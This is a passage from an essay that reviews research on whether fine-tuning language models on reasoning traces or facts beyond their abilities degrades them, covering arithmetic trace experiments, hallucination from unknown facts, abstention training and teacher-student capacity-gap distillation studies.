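If a trace depends on skills the student lacks, a developer can also teach those skills beforehand. Ben Slama and Armetta (2026), in *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, tried this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an already capable three-billion-parameter model. The task was to multiply a four- to six-digit number by a single digit. Their traces include every small operation: picking out a digit, multiplying it, adding the carry, checking whether the result has reached ten, and attaching the new digit to the answer so far.

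One copy of the model was trained directly on these traces and scored 13.5%. Another, which scored 42.1%, was trained first on the multiplication table and small additions, then on picking out digits, then on joining digits to a number, and only then on the full traces. The two scores may not be comparable, because the staged model could continue an unfinished answer up to ten times, and Ben Slama and Armetta do not make clear whether the other copy could do the same. They also give no score for the model before fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether either kind of fine-tuning helped or harmed it.

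The 42.1% accuracy is low given how well the model had learned the parts. Just before the final stage, it got 99.8% of the small sums and products right, 99% of the digit extractions and 99.5% of the joins. If each digit of a five-digit number took one multiplication, one addition, one extraction and one join, and errors were independent, about 91% of the answers would be correct. The real traces contain somewhat more operations, but not enough to explain the difference. The model may have forgotten some of the parts during the final stage, or it may have lost its place in the long procedure. In the second case, keeping track of the steps would itself be a skill the model had not mastered, even though it isn't a step in any trace.

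*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (Zhang and Parkes, 2023) took the idea of small increments further by having the model generate its own training examples. The model, ByT5, has 582 million parameters and reads text character by character. It was taught both "fast" addition, in which it gave the answer immediately, and "slow" addition, in which it added the last two digits, removed them, and stated the shorter problem that remained. After training on numbers of up to six digits, it could carry out the slow step almost perfectly on seven-digit numbers, but its fast answers at that length were still poor.

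The model then produced its own training examples for seven digits. It shortened each problem several times with the slow method, made a fast guess after each shortening, and took the majority answer. Further checks discarded problems when the model answered equivalent versions inconsistently. After training on these examples, it could add seven-digit numbers directly and moved on to eight. After 22 such rounds, it added numbers of up to 29 digits with more than 98% accuracy, without having seen a correct example longer than six digits from any outside source. Eventually errors accumulated in its examples and training stopped.

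Addition is easier than multiplication, because each column needs only two digits and a carry. But the approach resembles implicit chain of thought, in that the student first solves a problem in steps and then learns to do without them. In both experiments, the student learned to answer in one step, which it could not do before. These results are evidence that a model can gain a skill it lacked at the start if the training material is close enough to what it can already do.

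### When a student has the skill but does not use it

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) mixed examples that show the working with examples that give only the answer in one training set. They trained GPT-2-type models from random weights on 808,000 multiplications of two four-, five- or seven-digit numbers. When every example included the full longhand working, the models quickly learned to multiply, even at seven digits. A small model can therefore learn much longer multiplications than the ones Bai and colleagues' students failed on, if it can write out the steps.

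When only 10% or 25% of the examples included the working, accuracy stayed near zero under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. When the researchers instead sampled tokens according to the model's probabilities, accuracy in some runs rose to about the share of worked examples in the data. In those runs, a model trained on 25% worked examples wrote out the working about a quarter of the time and was nearly always right when it did. The rest of the time it guessed the product directly, with about a one in 10²ⁿ chance of being right for n-digit numbers.

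In the formula A = a·s + (1 − a)·b from the previous section, the attempt is now a direct guess, which the model makes with probability a = 0.75. Its success rate, s, is close to 0, while the success rate of the longhand method, b, is close to 1. Greedy decoding always chooses the direct guess when it is the more likely option, so a becomes 1 and accuracy falls close to zero. Consistent with this, the results changed from failure to success when worked traces made up around half of the data.

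The models in these runs had learned a longhand method that worked, but it was hidden because bare answers were common in the data and the models had also learned to answer directly, which they could not do correctly. Someone who looked only at the greedy score would wrongly conclude that they could not multiply. Tsilivis and colleagues fixed this quickly by switching to RL with a reward for correct answers. Almost all the rewarded solutions were longhand, so the models wrote longhand solutions more and more often, and in several settings accuracy rose from about 0 to 100%. RL did not help in the hardest setting, seven-digit numbers with 10% worked traces, where none of three runs had learned the longhand method.

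### Falls below the starting baseline

For multiplication, the first two parts of ACCount37's claim hold if the traces leave a large calculation unwritten and the student gets no other help with it. Students then learn to write down a product or a sum, but usually get it wrong. The third part, that training leaves the student worse than before, is hard to test with these experiments because Bai et al. and Tsilivis et al. started from random weights, and Ben Slama and Armetta give no baseline.

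Kasliwal did observe a sharp fall, but it came from the order of the training data rather than from traces that were too hard. The model had solved 260 of 300 one-digit divisions, but 20,000 steps later it solved none of them, and its multiplication score had fallen from 11.2% to 2.5%. By then the training program had reached the end of its data file and started again from the beginning, where the file contained only addition and subtraction, and the model got better at both.

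A closer test comes from a personal blog post, *GRPO, SFT, and teaching reasoning through arithmetic*. It used Qwen2.5-3B, a pretrained model that had not been fine-tuned, and Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. The blogger fine-tuned the model on 5,000 puzzles that require multiplication or division, each with a correct worked solution, and tested it on 300 others. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved in a single try and in at least one of ten tries.

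| Type of puzzle | One try, before | One try, after | Ten tries, before | Ten tries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs multiplication or division, three numbers | 1.5 | 23.8 | 13.5 | 36.5 |
| Needs multiplication or division, four numbers | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| Addition and subtraction only, three numbers | 12.9 | 8.6 | 73.4 | 19.1 |
| Addition and subtraction only, four numbers | 3.4 | 4.6 | 21.4 | 19.6 |

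The model improved on puzzles like those in its training data, but trivial solutions, such as multiplying by 1, make the improvement look larger than it is. When the blogger excludes them, the model's success rate on multiplication puzzles is only about 11% with ten tries. In most of its other multiplications, the model wrote convincing steps with wrong products.

The large fall was in the three-number puzzles that need only addition and subtraction. The capability-gap account could explain it if the model now tried to multiply where adding would have worked, but the post does not report how often that happened. The blogger attributes the fall to the model forgetting how to solve such puzzles, because the training data contained none. Less variety in the model's answers may also have contributed. With a single try, the score fell only from 12.9% to 8.6%, and ten tries help much less if they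 are nearly identical. The post reports nearly identical tries for a later version of the model, which still used the fixed wording of the training solutions.

Multiplication was probably not the only missing skill, either. To reach 82 from 48, 13 and 10, the training solution begins with 13 × 10 = 130 and then subtracts 48. The multiplication is easy, but finding which numbers to combine is hard, and the solutions never show a failed attempt or a change of plan. The model had to produce the right combination on the first try, much as Kasliwal's model had to produce a sum of six numbers.

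The blogger also trained the original model with RL, where only a correct equation earned the full reward. Before this training, 22% of the model's attempts at multiplication puzzles used a multiplication or division sign. After 200 rounds, none did, because such attempts had almost never succeeded. Its single-try score on three-number addition and subtraction puzzles rose from 12.9% to 80.2%. RL had a similar effect on the fine-tuned model, which stopped solving multiplication puzzles while its single-try score on the three-number addition and subtraction puzzles rose from 8.6% to 87.0%. RL discouraged the wrong products because it graded the model's own answers, which SFT never does.

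## Training on facts the model does not know

The argument about missing skills has an older version about missing facts. If the writer of a training answer knows something the model does not, the model may learn to make such statements as confidently as the writer does, without having the knowledge. The result is usually called hallucination, a fluent but false statement. This version has been tested in better experiments, because researchers can find out fairly well whether a model knows a fact by asking it many times.

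### Gao's and Schulman's arguments

Leo Gao's *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, starts from the observation that a demonstrator may know more or less than the model. A well-informed person seldom needs to ask a question before acting. A model that copies this person will ask just as seldom, although it needs to ask more often, and it then has to fill in the missing information itself. Let x be what the demonstrator writes and h the information that only the demonstrator has. A model that predicts the demonstrator as well as possible uses

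$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

When a model draws an answer from P(x), it in effect guesses h and then writes as if the guess were fact. If three birthplaces seem equally likely for a politician, the model picks one and states it as flatly as someone who had looked it up. Gao's main worry was that nothing in the text shows that the model guessed.

Gao also applied the argument to skills. Suppose that a person and a model can both use a calculator with a little effort, and that the person is better at mental arithmetic. The model copies how often the person uses the calculator, so it uses the calculator too rarely. It has the same information as the person and lacks only the ability to work out the answer. Gao made this argument four years before ACCount37 made a similar one, and Gao's version includes a better option, the calculator, that the model underuses. Gao did not test it either.

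John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar case in a lecture at the University of California, Berkeley, on 19 April 2023, which is the subject of Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. As The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the lecture, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Pretraining stores facts in the network. Schulman pictures them as a knowledge graph, a web of linked items.
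2. Fine-tuning on questions and answers teaches the model a function that works on this web and produces answers from it.
3. If the training data asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and the web contains "Sci-Fi", the model learns to report what it has stored.
4. If the data asks for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the web does not contain "Solo", the model learns to answer without knowing. The training answer is correct, but it still teaches the model to make things up.
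5. Whether an example is a good one therefore depends on the model, and the people who write the examples usually can't tell what the model has stored.

The same applies when another model writes the examples. Schulman predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers would learn to follow instructions and also to hallucinate more.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, described two possible outcomes of the fourth step. The model may memorise the one question and its answer, which is harmless but not very useful. Or it may generalise and learn to invent answers. Goldberg concluded that SFT alone can't produce a truthful model and that RL is necessary, because RL gives low scores to invented answers, which are usually wrong.

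In the comments, one reader objected that the argument applied only if fine-tuning left the stored facts alone, since a method that changes all the weights could add the missing fact, as pretraining does. Another pointed to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, where models after SFT hallucinated less than both the base models and the models with RL. A third replied that the advantage over RL held only for the largest model. The InstructGPT comparison did not separate familiar training facts from unfamiliar ones, so it could not show whether training on unfamiliar facts increases hallucination.

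### A teacher who sees more than the student

Research on imitation learning, mostly for robots and games, gives the argument a mathematical form. In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) studied teachers who can see things that their students cannot. In one example, a player chooses among several doors, say four. The first door opens with a fixed code that the player must find by trial and error, and opening it gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and two give −2, and the winning door changes at random from game to game. A player who cannot see which door wins should use the code. The teacher can see which door wins and always opens it.

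A student that copies the teacher as closely as possible ends up with the average of what the teacher does in all the situations that look the same to the student:

$$\pi^{\text{copy}}(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\pi^{\text{teacher}}(a \mid S) \;\middle|\; f(S) = o\,\right]$$

Here a is an action, S is the full situation, f(S) is the part the student can see, and o is what it sees now. In the game, the student opens each of the last three doors a third of the time and earns an average of (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or about −0.67, when it could have earned 1. It never tries the code, because the teacher never needed it. Later RL would have to find the code by chance, which is practically impossible if the code is long. Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the teacher's behaviour and the student's the imitation gap. For a language model, looking something up or admitting ignorance is like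 entering the code, since a writer who knows the answer has no reason to demonstrate either.

The student also draws the wrong conclusion from its own choice, a problem that Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call self-delusion. In the student's training data, whoever opened door 3 knew that it was the winning door. If the student now opens door 3 on a guess and treats this as one more observation, it becomes certain of winning. Writing θ for the winning door and do(a) for an action that the student chose itself,

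$$P(\theta = 3 \mid a = 3) = 1, \qquad P(\theta = 3 \mid \text{do}(a = 3)) = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Only the second value is right, because a choice made without knowing where the prize is gives no evidence about its location. Similarly, a language model that has made up a birthplace continues as though someone who knew the birthplace had written it. Ortega and colleagues note that neither a more powerful learner nor more data removes this bias. Removing it requires an expert who responds to the learner's own actions, much as in DAgger. The bias matters little when the rest of the text makes the hidden information clear.

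Unlike the winning door in the game, which keeps moving, the answer to a factual question such as who founded a company stays the same, so a model can memorise it.

### Sorting questions by what the model knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured what happens when a model memorises new facts. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized pretrained model from Google, and short questions about people, places and organisations. To find out which questions the model could already answer, they put each question in ten prompts, each with a different set of four solved examples. For each prompt they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 sampled answers, which gave 170 answers per question.

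A fact was HighlyKnown if the model's most probable answer was always right, MaybeKnown if that answer was right with only some prompts, WeaklyKnown if only sampled answers were ever right, and Unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. Of the questions in the full collection, 36% were Unknown and 24% were HighlyKnown.

They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts. The test questions concerned other facts, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. Test scores fell as the share of Unknown facts rose. But more Unknown facts also meant fewer known ones, so Gekhman and colleagues repeated the training with the Unknown facts removed. Removing them made almost no difference if training stopped after 5 to 10 epochs, when performance on a separate set of questions was best. By then the model had learned most of the known examples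 and few of the Unknown ones. After 50 epochs, when the models reproduced every training answer, those trained with Unknown facts did clearly worse than those trained without them.

A simple formula described the test accuracy, in percent, over the course of training:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

K and U are the numbers of known and Unknown examples the model has learned so far, each divided by the dataset size. Learning Unknown facts that make up a tenth of the data is therefore associated with a loss of about 0.8 points.

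Another set of runs used only one category of fact at a time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on all test questions and on the HighlyKnown ones.

| Facts in the training data | All questions, best point | All questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown, best point | HighlyKnown, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
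| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

Before fine-tuning, the model answered every HighlyKnown question correctly with all ten sets of examples, so 55.8% is well below where it started. The multiplication experiments mostly could not show a drop below the starting baseline. It took an extreme case to produce this one, in which the model trained only on Unknown facts and for far more epochs than it needed. The best training data contained facts that the model knew only unreliably, so examples slightly beyond what a model does consistently can be more useful than examples it already handles reliably.

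Gekhman and colleagues also found that as their model absorbed new facts, its other answers got worse. However, they tested only this one model, and only on short answers.

### Guessing in the style of the training data

Losing facts that the model knew is a different kind of harm from the one that Gao and Schulman described, which concerns questions the model could never answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested that one directly. Their hypothesis was that a model can't learn the right answer to each unfamiliar question, so it learns the single "blind guess" that gives the lowest total loss over all of them:

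$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

In this formula, s_i is the training target for example i. In SFT, the best blind guess gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar examples, for the same reason that a student spreads its probability over the digits it cannot compute.

Kang and colleagues trained two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In both training sets, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly in the first copy's training set, but were half B and half C in the second's. Both copies favoured the correct letter on new questions about familiar topics. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy's predictions moved towards an even spread and the second's towards half B and half C. The training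 sets differed only in their unfamiliar examples, so those examples must have caused the difference in predictions.

RL also produced blind guesses when the rewards favoured guessing. In one version, a correct answer earned 2 points, and a wrong answer or an abstention lost 3. Random guessing among four options then scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average, compared with −3 for abstaining, and the model guessed. When abstaining scored 0 instead, answering had a higher expected score only if the chance of being right was above 60%, and the model abstained on unfamiliar questions. Goldberg's case for RL therefore depends on how the developer scores abstentions.

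In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on theoretical work with Adam Kalai and other researchers at OpenAI, Vempala argues that training after pretraining makes hallucination worse mainly because "I don't know" scores as badly as an error. Under that scoring, a model does best by always guessing, even if its training data contains no unfamiliar facts. Vempala proposes giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an expression of uncertainty and a negative score for an error.

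### Later confirmations and a rival cause

Other researchers have found the same tendency outside short questions. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists studies that found more hallucination after training on unknown facts in long texts, and one from 2025 that traced it to individual claims in instruction data. In the long-text work, according to Gekhman and colleagues, Lin and others fine-tuned a model on text that a pretrained model had written either unaided or with retrieved documents. The text written with documents made the fine-tuned model less factual, presumably because the documents contained facts that were new to it.

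*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) kept different types of knowledge separate in the training data. New facts increased hallucination on both the trained task and other tasks, and the effect was worst when all the facts of one type were new. How new facts cluster may therefore matter as well as their overall share, which Gekhman and colleagues had varied. The same study links the errors to weaker attention to the names in the question. This fits a 2024 finding by Ghosal and colleagues, summarised in *PRISM* (2026), that fine-tuning on poorly stored facts can suppress cues specific to a subject, so the model gives a generic, plausible answer even when it has the right one stored.

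*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) presents the main challenge to Schulman's explanation. It compares three possible causes of hallucination: a lack of capacity, a learned habit of making unsupported statements (Schulman's explanation), and interference, in which storing new facts damages old ones. The experiments point to interference as a main cause, and the damage grows with the overlap between the new facts and the stored ones. When the researchers kept the model's outputs close to its earlier ones, the model learned the new facts with much less harm to the old ones. Freezing some of the weights also protected the old facts, but then the model did not keep the new ones.

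Interference explains Gekhman and colleagues' largest losses better than a habit of guessing. Their model had to answer every question both before and after training, so it could not have started answering more often. The damage was also smaller on types of question that were not in the training data, as one would expect if similar facts interfere most. In the formula for those questions, the coefficient for Unknown facts was −3.0 instead of −8.3. But the benefit of known facts shrank too, from 7.3 to 3.2, so this is only suggestive. Gekhman and colleagues interpreted the spread of damage to other types of question as a sign that the model had learned to give unsupported answers. Interference also does not explain why Kang and colleagues' models copied the answers to unfamiliar examples, so interference and a habit of guessing probably each account for part of the evidence.

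### Training a model to admit ignorance

If models copy the answers to unfamiliar examples, a developer can change those answers to "I don't know". R-Tuning, a method from 2023, made this idea widely known. Gekhman and colleagues tried it on a dataset in which half the facts were Unknown. The table shows the results per 100 test questions, calculated from the model's accuracy and the share of questions it answered.

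| Training answers for Unknown facts | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer, best point | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| True answer, 50 epochs | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know", best point | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know", 50 epochs | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

Accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer rose to 61.8% and stayed there with longer training. At the best stopping point, the model made about 35 fewer errors per 100 questions but also gave about 7 fewer correct answers. This tradeoff is worthwhile if an error does more than about a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good. It may not be worthwhile for a user who can easily check the answers.

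The new labels have to match what the particular model knows. Kang and colleagues relabelled the unfamiliar questions for one model and the same number of randomly chosen questions for another. The first model said "I don't know" more often as questions became less familiar, while the second said it equally often whether or not the question was familiar. Schulman had thought that SFT could teach a model how to express uncertainty but that RL would have to teach it when. The first model shows that SFT can partly teach when as well, if someone has first measured what the model knows. That measurement takes a lot of computation, and Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model runs to sort their questions. Labels made for one model may also be wrong for another. Goldberg warned that a student model trained on a GPT model's refusals may learn to refuse questions it could have answered.

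### From facts to skills

The argument applies better to facts than to skills, because knowing one fact seldom helps with another. After Gekhman and colleagues trained a model for 50 epochs on only Unknown facts, it answered just 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. A model can carry the habit of answering over to new questions without having the knowledge to answer them. Multiplication problems, by contrast, all follow the same rules, so a model that works out those rules from its training examples gets better at problems it has never seen, as the models that learned longhand multiplication did.

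ajitvr, a reader of Goldberg's essay, made a similar point about arithmetic, recalling a talk by Greg Brockman of OpenAI. As ajitvr recalled it, the model could add two 40-digit numbers but made mistakes adding a 40-digit number to a 25-digit one, and fine-tuning corrected this. ajitvr did not know whether the fine-tuning was SFT or RL, so the anecdote is weak evidence about either.

The harm also comes about differently: in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the Unknown facts did little damage until the model learned them, whereas ACCount37's student is worse off because it fails to learn what is in the traces. The experiment therefore does not confirm the capability-gap account for skills, even though both involve training data that goes beyond the model's abilities. Kang and colleagues' blind guess is the closer parallel, since the student there learns the form of the answers but not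 how to find the right one.

This remedy only partly applies to missing skills. "I don't know" is a reasonable answer to a question about an obscure founder, but a student that can't multiply two numbers in one step may still manage it in smaller steps or with Gao's calculator. Training it to refuse would waste that ability. Traces are also harder to sort than questions. A trace for a long multiplication may contain forty steps that the student can do and one that it can't, and asking the student for the final product 170 times would not reveal which step it can't do.

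## Whether a stronger teacher can make a worse student

Developers usually pick a teacher, collect its correct solutions and train the student on them, a practice known as distillation. They rarely check whether the student could do each step. If the capability-gap account is right, traces from a much stronger teacher could be worse training material than those from a weaker one, because the stronger teacher is more likely to skip steps or use techniques that the student lacks.

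Several studies have found that a much stronger teacher can produce a worse student, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. "Worse" here means worse than a student trained by a weaker teacher, so both students may have improved during training. The similarly named capability-gap account is a different claim, which gives a reason why a single student performs worse after training than it did before.

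### Origins in image classification

Researchers first noticed the capacity gap in image classifiers, where the student learns from both the correct label and the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible label. Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, trained a small network, ResNet18, on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Without a teacher, its error rate was 30.24%. With teachers whose error rates were 30.24%, 26.70% and 23.85%, the student's error rates were 30.57%, 30.79% and 30.95%. The student did slightly worse as the teacher improved.

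Cho and Hariharan concluded that a small network can't imitate a large one closely. On a smaller set of images, one student disagreed with its smallest teacher on 4.05% of test images and with its largest on 4.81%. But a lack of capacity can't explain why the ResNet18 student also did slightly worse with a ResNet18 teacher than with none. It seems to have imitated the teacher for too long. When Cho and Hariharan switched the teacher off partway through training and continued with the correct labels alone, the three students' error rates fell to 29.01%, 29.16% and 29.35%, all lower than that of the student without a teacher. The student with the best teacher still had the highest error rate of the three.

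*Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant* (2019) also found that a student can get worse as the gap between it and its teacher widens, and proposed using a network of intermediate size to pass the knowledge on. Cho and Hariharan tried a similar chain and found it no better than learning from the large network directly. *Reducing the Teacher-Student Gap via Spherical Knowledge Distillation* (2020) called this problem the "capacity gap", and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found the same pattern in language models, where improving the teacher beyond a certain point makes the student worse.

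These results apply only loosely to traces, which contain the teacher's words but not its probabilities. In an early experiment with traces, *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) found no capacity gap. Several versions of GPT-3 taught a student with 6.7 billion parameters, whose accuracy closely followed the teacher's.

### Ten students and two pairs of teachers

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) reported a capacity gap in learning from reasoning traces. Starting from the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, they fine-tuned ten instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama students with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

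The first comparison used two teachers of the same size. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote long traces with reflection and backtracking, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote short ones. The second compared a large teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with a small one, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The table gives each Qwen student's average score on five mathematics tests, in percent.

| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
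|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with up to three billion parameters did better with short traces, and larger ones did better with long traces. The Llama students followed the same pattern, although the difference at 3B was only 0.6 points. The small teacher was better only for the smallest students.

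The evidence is better for trace length than for teacher size. Two of the five tests are small (AIME has 30 problems and AMC has 40), yet each counts for a fifth of the average. The 0.5B student averaged 3.5 points higher with the small teacher, but 2.5 of those points come from AMC, where it solved seven problems instead of two. With pairs of Gemma or Llama teachers, no student of 3B or smaller scored as much as two points lower with the larger teacher. By contrast, on the 5,000-problem MATH test, the 1.5B student scored 41.6% after training on long traces and 52.3% after training on short ones.

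Li and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which is the same size as the general 1.5B student but specialises in mathematics. Long traces disadvantaged it much less than the general student, and it gained more from the large teacher. They suggest that small models struggle with strong teachers because they know too little about the subject. The result supports the capability-gap account over an explanation based on size alone. But it comes from a single pair of models, and the specialist had also seen far more mathematical writing, so it may have done better because the style of the traces was more familiar. The small base models had larger gaps than the versions tuned to follow instructions, which also suggests that familiarity matters.

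In one example, a small student trained on long traces kept repeating its reasoning and never stopped. It seems to have learned to reconsider without learning the skill of using that to reach a decision. The words whose ranking changed most in training were also stylistic, such as "wait" and "But".

As a remedy, Li and colleagues proposed mix distillation, which combines one part harder traces with four parts easier ones. A 3B Qwen student averaged 45.9% when trained on a mix of long and short traces, compared with 40.3% for long traces alone and 43.4% for short ones. Mixing traces from large and small teachers gave 45.8%, compared with 39.7% for the large teacher alone and 39.4% for the small one. They argued that the easier traces bring the data closer to what the student would write itself.

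### The missing baseline

None of these scores shows whether fine-tuning helped. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) repeated the experiments on the six Qwen students with the published code and data, and also tested each student before fine-tuning. In most cases fine-tuning had made the student worse, so the "better" teacher was often the one that did less harm.

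After training on the large teacher's traces, Llama-3.1-8B solved 37.6% of the MATH test, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B solved 47.4%. The small teacher's traces gave almost the same result. The 8B model is unlikely to have lacked skills that the 3B model had, so something else probably explains its lower score.

Kajitsuka and colleagues don't settle what causes the damage, but they list four possibilities: the student forgets what it knew, the style of the traces doesn't suit it, the training data differs from what it will meet in use, or the traces are poorer than the material its developers had already trained it on. None of these explanations requires that the student lack a skill. Even so, researchers still appeal to the capacity gap. For example, *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites Li and colleagues for the claim that small students learn better from short solutions.

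Kajitsuka and colleagues also object that Li and colleagues kept a problem only if both teachers in a comparison had solved it, which left 4,539 problems for comparing sizes and 5,383 for comparing lengths. This allows a comparison of two traces for the same problem, but it discards every problem that only the stronger teacher solved. A developer would keep those problems, which are a large part of the reason to use a stronger teacher.

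The filter also makes the capability-gap account harder to test. The size comparison includes only problems that a 3B model can solve, which removes the traces most likely to require a skill the student lacks. A third objection is that some students were larger than their teacher. A 32B student probably has little to learn from a 3B model, so it is not surprising that it did better with the 72B teacher.

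### Fewer updates instead of better data

The mixed data had an advantage unrelated to its content. In the published code, mix distillation processed 20 examples per weight update on each processor, while ordinary distillation processed two. Both ran for two epochs at the same learning rate, so the mixed-data students received a tenth as many updates.

Kajitsuka and colleagues retrained a 7B student using the same number of examples per update for every method. On 500 MATH problems, training on the large teacher's traces alone now worked as well as training on the mixture, or better. In this comparison, the apparent benefit of mixing had come largely from training less. They did not repeat the test for long and short traces, or with the 3B students for which Li and colleagues reported their main results.

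Runs with fewer updates also lost less accuracy. Kajitsuka and colleagues take this as a sign of over-updating, in which every update moves the student further from a well-tuned starting point. Cho and Hariharan's image classifiers also did better when imitation stopped early. However, if a capability gap were the cause, less training would also do less damage, because the student would have less time to pick up a habit it can't carry out. One could test the two explanations by giving a student the same number of updates on traces that contain only steps it has mastered. If its accuracy fell by the same amount, missing skills would not be the cause.

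### Fifteen tasks that the students could not yet do

To compare teachers more fairly, Kajitsuka and colleagues looked for tasks where fine-tuning was likely to help. They used BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning puzzles, and chose the 15 tasks on which the teachers' average accuracy was more than 30 percentage points above the students'. For each teacher, they kept every trace that led to a correct answer. The students had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The comparison of sizes used a 14B and a 72B teacher, and the comparison of trace lengths used the same two 32B teachers as before.

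Most students now improved. Both teachers improved the students consistently on 11 tasks in the comparison of teacher sizes and on 10 in the comparison of trace lengths. On those tasks, Kajitsuka and colleagues checked whether the small or short-trace teacher did better with the smallest students and lost its lead as student size increased. They found this pattern in 8 of the 11 tasks for teacher size but in only 2 of the 10 for trace length. With Gemma teachers of 9B and 27B, it appeared in one of five tasks.

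The count of 8 in 11 tasks is weaker evidence for a capacity gap than it looks. The eight are exactly the tasks where the 0.5B student scored higher with the 14B teacher, and in five of them the lead from using that teacher was between 2 and 8 points. Each result comes from a single training run, and most tests have 100 questions, so two equally good students can easily differ by 7 points. Noise can create an apparent capacity gap, although Kajitsuka and colleagues argue that it would tend to hide one. If the two teachers were equally good, the smaller one would still come out ahead with the smallest student about half the time, and a lucky lead would usually shrink at the next student size. Only three of the leads, of 15, 16 and 26 points, are large enough to take seriously individually. Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated four tasks with three random seeds, and no capacity gap survived, but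 none of the four was among the eight that had shown a gap for teacher size.

When one teacher was much more capable than the other, its students did better or about as well. This finding rests on only two tasks, sorting words alphabetically and completing a sequence of brackets. The better teacher's students did better mainly because it supplied more correct traces. On the bracket task, the 72B teacher contributed 90 correct traces and the 14B teacher 49, and their students' scores differed by 18.5 points on average. When both teachers were limited to the 44 problems they had both solved, the difference shrank to 3.25 points. Over all 15 tasks, the same restriction turned the large teacher's 0.5-point lead into a 1.4-point deficit. The stronger teacher's individual traces were therefore no better for the students, and perhaps slightly worse.

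In the bracket task, the student also learned a skill it had almost entirely lacked. The 1.5B student solved 1% of the problems before training, even with worked examples in the prompt. After training on the 72B teacher's 90 traces, it solved 49.7% on average over three runs. If ACCount37's comment is read strongly, the student should have learned to attempt the task but kept failing. Some of the gain may come from learning the required format better, but the worked examples had already shown the student what an answer looks like.

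### Better students that lost more

Fine-tuning tended to help when the gap in ability between teacher and student was large. It mostly helped on the puzzles, which Kajitsuka and colleagues had chosen for their large gap, and mostly harmed performance on the mathematics tests, where the gap never reached the 30-point threshold. If a large gap caused the harm, we would expect the opposite. Part of the reason is that a student with a low score has more to gain and less to lose.

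Three other tasks show the same thing in more detail, with differences of 20 to 30 points. The table gives the percent accuracy of the smallest and largest students on two of them.

| Task and student | Before | 14B teacher | 72B teacher | 32B teacher, short traces | 32B teacher, long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step arithmetic, 0.5B | 27 | 58 | 89 | 62 | 83 |
| Multi-step arithmetic, 7B | 95 | 73 | 88 | 96 | 82 |
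| Object counting, 0.5B | 48 | 53 | 40 | 43 | 26 |
| Object counting, 7B | 82 | 55 | 56 | 53 | 40 |

In arithmetic, the weakest student gained the most, and its largest gain came from the strongest teacher. The 7B student, which was missing the fewest skills, had the largest losses. It had little left to learn in arithmetic and got worse with three of the four teachers. In counting, it lost at least 26 points with every teacher, too much to be chance.

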